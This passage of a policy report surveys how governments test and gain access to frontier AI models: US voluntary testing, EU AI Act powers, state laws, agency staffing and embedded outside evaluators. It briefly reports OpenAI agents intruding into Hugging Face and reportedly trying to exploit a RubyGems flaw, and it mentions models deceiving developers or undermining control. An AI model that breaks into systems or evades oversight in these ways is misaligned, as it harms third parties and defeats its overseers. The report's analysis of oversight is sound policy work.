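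Tillipman expects pressure to come from government purchasing rather than from licences. Every major American developer sells to the government or wants to. An agency could refuse to buy models that have not been through the government's tests, or score bidders higher for taking part. A bidder that skipped the tests would break no law but might lose the contract. Contractors could then demand the same of their suppliers, so a developer with no government contract might still have to have its models tested.

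Frontier model tests could plausibly become a practical condition of selling to the government, though no agency is known to have made them a condition of a contract. Tillipman describes a precedent in FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies and soon became a practical condition of selling to them. Congress later wrote it into law. She also argues that agencies will want a central test to rely on, because few of their buyers could judge a frontier model's hacking ability themselves.

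Testing therefore still looks largely voluntary, but developers have much less choice about when to release a major model. They also lack most of the protections of an ordinary licensing system. A drug company, for example, knows roughly what evidence it must submit and can challenge a refusal. Under the June order, the NSA's director can designate a model using a secret threshold, whether or not its developer has asked, and the order gives nobody a right to appeal. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

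### Washington's request about UK testing

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it lost some of that access in September 2026 for reasons unrelated to its work. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Politico report of September 24. An American official said that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

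Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22.

The official's claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with what happened in April, when UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview about a week before the press first reported that CAISI was testing the model. CAISI may have started earlier in private, but there is no public sign that UK AISI had to wait for CAISI. In July, the two institutes jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3.

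On October 11, 17 days after the request was first reported, the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the administration. Anthropic had been withholding Mythos 5.1 for longer than those 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, adds that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the public evidence for the reversal is rather thin.

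American officials reasonably wanted to repair any flaws a new model could find in US government software before more people had the model. But giving one experienced foreign institute access adds little risk, and it could have tested the models at the same time as CAISI without slowing anyone down. If the Americans use their whole testing period and the developer then releases the model, the British institute cannot test it before release.

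The episode shows that a foreign institute needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government. If each agrees nine times out of ten, independently of the other, the institute can test 81% of models. Its chance of testing five in a row is about 35%, compared with 59% if it needed only the developer's consent. Real decisions are not independent, since a government that objects to one model may well object to the next. This is worse for the institute, because it could miss several related models in succession and lose the comparisons that make its results useful.

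### Merits and defects of voluntary testing

Voluntary testing has been fast. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were in place in 2024, two years before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, while the EU's AI Office apparently never got access to it.

Trust probably also brings deeper access, since a developer that fears a fine might hand over only what the law requires, in a form that is hard to use. Developers also benefit when government testers find flaws in their models, which is the best reason to expect voluntary testing to continue.

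Voluntary testing is weakest when the interests of developers and governments diverge. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A developer with an alarming model has the most reason to delay a test, and CAISI cannot require the test under a voluntary agreement.

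Some secrecy is justified. If CAISI published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn from the methods. Tillipman accepts this but objects to secrecy about the standard itself and about any way to challenge a decision. Tech Policy Press opposes secret, ad hoc decisions on commercial grounds, arguing that few foreign businesses will want to depend on models that can be "unplugged overnight". The risk of losing access this way has been real since June 12.

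The secrecy also favours large companies. A developer that has read the framework knows roughly when its model will count as covered and can schedule testing and launch around that, while a smaller rival has to guess. This disadvantage is slight for a company whose models are far from the threshold, but much greater for one close to it that plans an open-weight release. Once anyone can download the model, the developer cannot take it back if officials object a week later.

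The June order also lets the government help choose the trusted partners that get early access to a covered model. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party's national committee access before an election and refuses the other. Nobody has reported such a case, but if the government kept both the rules and the list of partners secret, outsiders would struggle to detect one.

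### Getting the results to sector regulators

No public record shows that CAISI has sent its results on an unreleased model to the SEC, the Federal Reserve or any other financial regulator, though it may have done so privately.

The June order gives the Treasury more influence than any other financial body. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were jointly responsible for designing the tests and the voluntary framework. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, so results could easily reach at least one bank supervisor. But the order does not mention the SEC or the Federal Reserve, and does not require anyone to share results with bank supervisors.

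The order's vulnerability clearinghouse will coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, but it will not fill this gap. A bank might receive a repair and install it promptly without its examiner learning how quickly the new model could exploit the next flaw.

Tillipman reports that in March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support the testing of AI tools on a platform that federal agencies use. CAISI could sign similar memoranda with the SEC and the bank supervisors, probably without a new law. Each memorandum could name the staff who would receive results and set a deadline for sending them, such as five working days after a test.

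A two-page summary of the findings and the test's limits would be enough. A bank supervisor, for example, can reconsider how long banks may take to install security updates without seeing the exploits.

Regulators should also be able to ask for tests. CAISI's cyber specialists might never think to check whether a model tends to give a hundred funds the same advice, or whether it can get past the identity checks at a broker's call centre. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors develop a test on a mock version of the model and then submit the test to be run on the real one. SEC staff could design a test this way without holding the model, and CAISI could run it alongside its own tests.

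Tillipman proposes a larger reform in which CAISI would set and publish a common testing method, and approved outside assessors would apply it. The NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex instead of controlling the decision. Sector regulators could read the standard and most of the findings without a security clearance. CAISI would need more resources and a firmer basis in law, which only Congress can provide.

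Developers might share less with CAISI if they knew that enforcement agencies would see the results. This is a fairly weak objection to sharing results with bank supervisors, who regulate banks and could agree to use the results only for that purpose. It is a stronger objection to sharing them with the SEC, because Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are public companies, and a test result that delayed one of their models could be material information that the company had not disclosed. An agreement would have to settle whether the SEC could use such a result to investigate the developer. If it could, the developer's lawyers would want to approve every test. But the SEC would struggle to defend a promise never to use the result if the company had misled investors about the model. A workable compromise might be to give SEC examiners only the findings about what the model can do,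 and make its enforcement staff request anything else through a formal investigation.

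## Legal powers to demand information and access

A developer can refuse to show CAISI or UK AISI a model without breaking any law. Some governments now have powers to prevent such refusals. The laws on frontier AI impose four different duties, and a developer may owe one without owing the others:

- A duty to register makes a developer tell an agency that it exists, or that it is building a model above a certain size.
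- A duty to report makes it send certain facts at fixed times, or after events such as a security breach, without anyone asking.
- A duty to answer requests begins only when an agency asks for something.
- A duty to open a model to testing lets the agency's testers, or experts it appoints, examine the model itself.

Registration and reporting requirements work even if the agency knows nothing, because the developer has to act first. To request information or demand a test, the agency must already know which company to approach. Some laws also require it to show that they cover the model, which may take the same information it is seeking. This circularity makes internal models harder to scrutinise. But an agency still needs testing to check what developers report.

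### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act contains all four duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 computing operations in training. The act presumes that a model above that level poses a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The developer of such a model must also report serious incidents involving it. Four articles give the Commission its powers to investigate and punish.

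| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess whether a developer is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it | The information it has is insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Tell a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; orders to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
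| 101 | Impose a fine | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave false information, or failed to comply with a request or measure |

The Commission can request information without suspecting wrongdoing. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Access to a model is harder to get. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. If the Office only wants to check compliance, it must also have found the information from Article 91 insufficient. This second condition does not apply when it investigates a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's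 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its annual turnover.

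The act does not specify how deep the access can go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model, up to everything the developer's employees can access. Its testers can inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. NIST has not announced access this deep for CAISI. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers did, so that its test questions stay private.

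The same regulation lets the Commission intervene before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. A fine takes longer because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years from the offence to decide on a fine.

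### Models not yet on the EU market

These powers are clearest for a model that Europeans can already buy. Lawyers disagree about how far they reach before release.

The case against the Commission relies on the act's definitions. The act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose model, and it defines a "provider" as someone who puts a model on the market. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the lawyer Zhang Ying argues that the duties to document, test and secure a model and to report incidents therefore apply only once the model is released. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the act's exemption for testing before release also counts against the Commission.

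The Commission can reply that a developer must notify it while still building a large model, so the act evidently applies to some extent before release. The exemption for testing also does not cover tests "in real world conditions", and a model that breaks into another company's servers is operating in real-world conditions. But the act defines such tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is not part of that purpose. The power to keep a model off the market also seems to assume authority over unreleased models, but it could mean only the power to stop further sales of a model already on the market, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the act it implements.

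Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Herbosch (2026) is less confident, arguing in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion but may not require developers to report future incidents. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the Commission could evaluate models before release. This fairly summarizes the Commission's position, but no court has confirmed that position.

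The Commission's position is strongest when a company already sells other models in Europe, because the Commission can then ask for anything necessary to assess the company's compliance. If an internal model can access the servers that store a public model's weights, a question about the internal model is plainly relevant to the public model's security. A demand to test the internal model itself would be harder to justify.

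The same uncertainty would have affected Mythos Preview in April 2026, since almost all the partners Anthropic named were American. Even with its August powers, the AI Office might have had to argue first that the model was on the EU market. It would have found it much easier to justify asking Anthropic for documents than demanding access to the model.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

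Virkkunen described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models, physically and against hackers, from theft by humans or AIs. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way their models are used after release. The Commission sent these questions to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it had already been in close contact with others. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received them.

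More than 30 companies received a different set of questions, about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests. Huxiu's article gives the impression that more than 30 companies had to answer questions about systemic risk, which makes the safety inquiry look much broader than it was.

The press also disagreed about what happens if a company does not reply. Stan reported that the Commission could fine it for the refusal alone, while Euractiv described a second request before any fine. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so Stan is right about the power, but Euractiv probably describes how the Commission will use it. In EU competition cases, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a "simple" request, but not for declining to answer. If it still wants the information, it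 then issues a binding decision.

The AI Office's caution is deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with developers the Office's "first tool of choice". But Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

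No public record shows that the Commission has used Article 92 to demand access to a model. The Office has sought advice on "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, so it may still be deciding how to run them. However, in its August questions, the Office asked how the company guards the weights and treats outsiders' warnings, which a regulator could not learn by testing a public model.

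The duty to report incidents has been harder to apply, because the act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. If a developer interprets "serious" narrowly, the Office may have to learn of an incident from the press.

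### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier developers. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass the American threshold in about 29 days and the European one in less than three.

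The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York also exempts accredited colleges doing academic research, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start in January 2028 |
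| Registration | None | With a new office in the Department of Financial Services | A disclosure to the state |
| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments go to the Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk assessments go to the new office | Risk assessments and yearly audits |
| State's right to test a model | None | None | None |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. California's law defines these as risks of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Developers there also publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

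California requires less disclosure about models used only inside a company than about released ones. It defines "deploying" a model as making it available to someone outside the company, so a purely internal model never triggers the public report. Large developers must still assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Huxiu adds that California counts the computing power used for later retraining towards the threshold, and that the Illinois law explicitly covers development.

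Developers must also report certain incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face intrusion caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could therefore plausibly have argued that it did not have to report the intrusion to California.

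None of the three states can demand a model and test it. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks but leaves others to judge them. Illinois comes closest to independent checking because it requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year to confirm that they follow their own frameworks. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York dropped a similar requirement after negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. These audits can catch a developer that breaks its commitments, but they are much less useful when the developer has committed to little.

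*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 authors led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind these laws. Governments do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules, and waiting for proof could be dangerous. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Public bodies are supposed to verify what the companies tell them.

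California relies more on trust than on verification because, as Kwon and Casper pointed out, it receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI automating AI research, which would happen mostly inside companies. One member of that team has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the reports, so the team knows the subject well but is not entirely detached from it.

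The easiest improvement would be to let the Office of Emergency Services ask follow-up questions about a summary and see the tests it is based on. California's attorney general can already investigate suspected violations, but a misleading summary may not look suspicious to someone who hasn't seen the data.

### Federal bills on mandatory testing

No federal law gives an American agency a general right to test frontier models. The most direct attempt to create one is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, a company with $20 billion in annual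 revenue would take about 20 months to accumulate fines equal to the EU's maximum of 3% of revenue.

An earlier bipartisan bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, would have created a Commerce Department office to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. It lapsed when that Congress ended. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress meets. Democrats won control of both houses in November 2026, so supporters of mandatory testing may have a better chance if they reintroduce the bill. They would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and his June order rejected compulsory licensing.

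Congress might also pass a weaker law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers publish, and notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A federal law that copied California's disclosure rules and overrode state laws could end the Illinois audits without giving anyone the right to test a model. If Congress revives the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it should also close the gap that Kwon and Casper identified, which is that the bill's ban applies only when a model leaves the company.

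### A model that never leaves the company

If a developer trains a model above every legal threshold, uses it to speed up its own research and never sells it, the company's other activities determine which authorities could find out about the model.

If the company also sells other models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, California would probably hear about the model first, because the company would send a summary of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services within about three months. A vague summary might not reveal that a separate model exists, though. New York would get a similar summary from 2027, and auditors in Illinois could look at the company's precautions from 2028. The AI Office could ask the company about its internal models under Article 91. It could also demand to test the model, but the company would have a decent argument for refusing. CAISI could test the model only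 if the company invited it to.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model used only inside a company depends partly on what the model does. A recital in the Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding, exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only tidies up the company's accounts would be exempt. But if the model writes most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, the AI Office could argue that the model is essential to that product.

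A company with no products could avoid nearly all of these requirements, even if investors had given it billions of dollars to build a very capable model. With less than $500 million in revenue, it would not count as a large developer in any of the three states, so it would not owe California a summary of internal risks. It would have to report a critical safety incident there, but only after something had gone badly wrong. The EU's AI Office would have little basis for requesting information, because the company would have nothing on the EU market. Officials might learn of the model only from an employee or from the company's purchases of chips and electricity.

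A large hedge fund that trained a model for its own trading would be easier for regulators to reach. The state laws would apply if its revenue and the model were large enough. If its manager was a registered adviser, the manager would also have to answer questions from SEC examiners. The SEC, which has no special powers over AI, would then have a stronger right to ask questions than CAISI does.

A federal rule briefly covered all these companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, identify who held the weights and share safety test results, whether or not they planned to sell the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

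A similar duty to register, triggered by training regardless of a company's revenue, would be the simplest way to close the gap. Complying would take a company little effort, since anyone who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run knows roughly how much computing power it will use. The agency would still need a right to ask questions and test the model, but it would know which companies and models to examine.

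### Objections to compulsion

Developers worry that a regulator's files could expose their trade secrets. The EU's implementing regulation prohibits the Commission from disclosing business secrets, and the Commission's outside experts must follow strict security rules. If the Commission uses one company's documents in a case against another, it normally shows unredacted versions only to named outside lawyers and experts. For three years after the investigation, these lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they go to work for a company in the same market.

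These protections are good, but companies may still oppose inspection in principle. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed to let officials inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The firms objected strongly, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020. A right to inspect models would probably last longer if regulators asked for source code or weights only when a test required them.

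That would also reduce the risk of theft, as would testing on the developer's own machines. The EU's power to switch off logging keeps the tests secret from the developer, but if a thief stole a tester's password, the developer might not notice the intrusion. The Commission could largely solve this by keeping its own logs and checking them during the test.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that most need testing. If ten engineers, each costing $1 million a year, spent two months helping the testers, the company would spend about $1.7 million. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company just above the threshold that American state laws use to define a large developer. The EU's systemic-risk rules have no revenue threshold, so the cost could be a much larger share of a small developer's revenue. The Commission should take this into account when it sets deadlines and decides how much access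 to demand.

Companies also complain about a patchwork of state laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states and 150 enacted. Few of those laws concern frontier models, and the ones that do are very similar. A developer could reuse most of its California paperwork in New York. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the convergence of these two states' laws, the first on frontier models, more important than their remaining differences.

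Conflict between the EU and the United States is much harder to resolve. In June 2026, American export controls barred every foreign national from Mythos 5. If the Commission had already held the powers that take effect in August and had demanded access, Anthropic could not have complied with both the Commission and the US government. If Anthropic had obeyed the US government, the Commission could not have tested the model. It might also have struggled to fine the company, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence.

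The Commission could appoint American experts to run the tests in the United States. They would still have to report to Brussels, and export controls might cover the technical details of any attack the model produced. A short account of the dangers would be easier to send and might be enough for the Commission to decide whether to restrict the model in Europe. For anything more detailed, the EU and the United States would have to agree in advance on what testers can share, because a developer cannot decide that for them.

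## Staffing agencies and using outside evaluators

The EU AI Office can now demand a model's weights, but it needs experts who can analyze them, and those experts can earn far more at the companies they would inspect. An agency can try to hire such experts, share experts with other agencies, or rely on outside evaluators who already work inside the developers.

### Pay and hiring times

The table compares published salaries. The developers' figures leave out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

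| Employer and job | Published pay |
|---|---|
| US federal government, most professional staff | At most $197,200 (2026) |
| SEC, top of the staff scale | More than $250,000 |
| UK AISI, researchers and engineers | £65,000 to £145,000 (2025) |
| Anthropic, research scientists | About $315,000 to $560,000 (2025) |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 (December 2025) |

The lowest Anthropic salary here is 60% above the ordinary federal maximum. AISI's top rate is about $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound, and more than half of it is a special allowance on top of normal civil-service pay. The developers' job advertisements are at least about a year old, and the salaries they offer have probably risen since.

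The SEC's history suggests that better pay helps an agency keep its staff. In 2001 the GAO reported that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Congress let the SEC match the bank regulators' pay in 2002, and by the 2010s departures were rare. The end of the dot-com boom also contributed by making private jobs scarcer. Better pay did not prevent the departures of 2025, when the government paid employees to leave.

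Hiring is also slow. The average federal hire took about 101 days in fiscal 2023, against a target of 80, and a top-secret clearance took about eight months in late 2024. Someone who applied on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and waited the average time at each step, could see classified test results in about March 2027. Temporary clearances can shorten the wait, and much testing needs no clearance. The federal civil service is also largely closed to non-citizens, who make up a large share of AI researchers in the United States.

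Some people do accept the pay cut. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The institute could offer them technical work on several companies' models, something no single developer can offer. An agency that offers only document review would have a harder time recruiting people like them.

### Special pay, fellowships and secondments

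Agencies can ask for exemptions from the normal rules. In December 2023 the US Office of Personnel Management let agencies hire for certain AI jobs without the usual ranking of candidates. Higher pay would not cost much. Raising the salaries of 50 specialists from $200,000 to $350,000 would cost $7.5 million a year, though each would then earn more than the cabinet secretary in charge.

The more serious problem is how long such exemptions take to set up. In December 2014, Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, to create its own pay system for cybersecurity staff. The department launched it in November 2021.

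Fixed-term fellowships avoid some of this, because a researcher may accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. The SEC has brought in accountants on two-year fellowships since the 1970s. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced a much larger scheme, the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years on salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

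Short terms mean constant recruitment. A unit of 40 specialists who each stay two years must hire 20 people a year, compared with eight if they stay five. If a fellow needs six months to learn how the agency works, that takes up a quarter of a two-year term. Short terms are reasonable for people who test models, since their knowledge goes out of date quickly anyway, but bad for people who write rules, because a rule can take longer to finish than a fellowship lasts.

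An agency can also borrow experts through secondments, which let them keep their jobs elsewhere. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has done this since 2017 through a scheme called Industry 100, in which companies lend staff, often part-time, and keep paying them. The main American law on such loans, passed in 1970, covers universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not ordinary companies. Under that law, CAISI could perhaps borrow a tester from a nonprofit evaluator, but not an engineer from OpenAI.

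That restriction is sensible for any work that involves judging a developer, because an engineer on loan from one developer would see its rivals' secrets and then return to that developer. The same engineer could build test software or train bank examiners with much less risk.

### Fees and the drug-review precedent

Developers could pay for their own supervision. Anthropic is already paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A compulsory fee on developers would create such a pool.

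The best-known precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, companies pay the FDA to review new drugs, whether or not it approves them. The fee for a full application is about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and in return promised to meet deadlines. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

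The deadlines may have compromised safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed part of the data. The fees also made the FDA dependent on the industry. They now pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs, and every five years the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies before Congress renews the law.

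Charging a fee would work better for AI than copying the bargain drug companies have with their regulator. A drug company pays because it cannot sell a drug without approval. A developer that tests with CAISI voluntarily could stop if CAISI charged for testing, so the law has to require the fee. Lawmakers should also keep developers out of any negotiation over how long tests take.

The cost would be modest. A unit of 100 experts at $500,000 each, including computing and overheads, would cost $50 million a year. If five developers split this equally, each would pay $10 million, which is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

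The basis for the fee matters more. The European Commission already charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision, and platforms without a profit have paid nothing. Frontier developers have often run at a loss, so a fee on profit might collect little from the companies that need the most attention. Revenue or training compute would be a better basis. Fees also don't guarantee an agency its budget. Charges on securities sales cover the SEC's spending, but Congress still decides how much the SEC may spend.

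### Shared units and AI tools

Most regulators will never need a full team of model testers. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, proposed a shared hub where regulators could pool expertise. Four British regulators already work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which ran a joint advice service for companies for about a year from 2024. The service shows that regulators can coordinate, but not that they can test a frontier model together.

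Pooling specialists reduces the number needed if agencies need help at different times. Suppose nine regulators each need four specialists on average, with a standard deviation of two, and each wants enough staff to cover two standard deviations above the average. Each would hire eight people separately, for a total of 72. If their needs are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √9 × 2 = 6, so a shared unit would need 36 + 12 = 48.

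The saving disappears if all the regulators need help at once. With perfectly correlated needs, the standard deviation is 18 and the unit would need 72 people again. The week of the Mythos announcement came close to this. A shared unit therefore needs a rule for deciding whose questions come first, and each regulator still needs a few people who can ask good questions.

AI tools could free some staff for this work. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in a report for S&P Global, describe a tool at Italy's securities regulator that cut the time to check a green bond's disclosures from four hours to ten minutes. At a central bank they interviewed, an AI agent shortened a risk review from a week to less than a day. The report includes no comparable figures for errors. One of the organisations behind it owns a platform for government technology, so that organisation has an interest in the subject.

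In a 2025 survey of supervisory authorities, only 2% had sustained use of generative AI, and 54% said they lacked the ability to assess or oversee AI tools.

The SEC receives more than 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year. *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026), written by consultants for Bloomberg Government, proposes that generative AI do the first sorting. If a person needs 15 minutes for each tip, that would save 11,250 hours a year, the work of about six full-time employees. The larger gain would come from spotting links between tips that no single reader would notice, but neither use would help the SEC judge a frontier model.

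### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators already have the skills that agencies lack. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised these evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators this kind of access in October. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), named METR as the first team to receive it. Six METR employees have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

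METR's first reports under these terms came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also published its view, awkward for Anthropic, that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help rival developers. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Even a narrowly defined category of redactions can cover most of the important evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

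On November 16, OpenAI announced four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with Anthropic's. A dash means there is no clear public figure or term.

| Arrangement | Work | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; broad risk assessment | No cash | No veto; redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; whether models try to undermine control | — | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
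| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of monitoring | No cash | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | No cash; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

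These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

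Apollo's terms on those conversations are unusual. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish the sort of remark that would help an evaluator decide where to look. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a remark.

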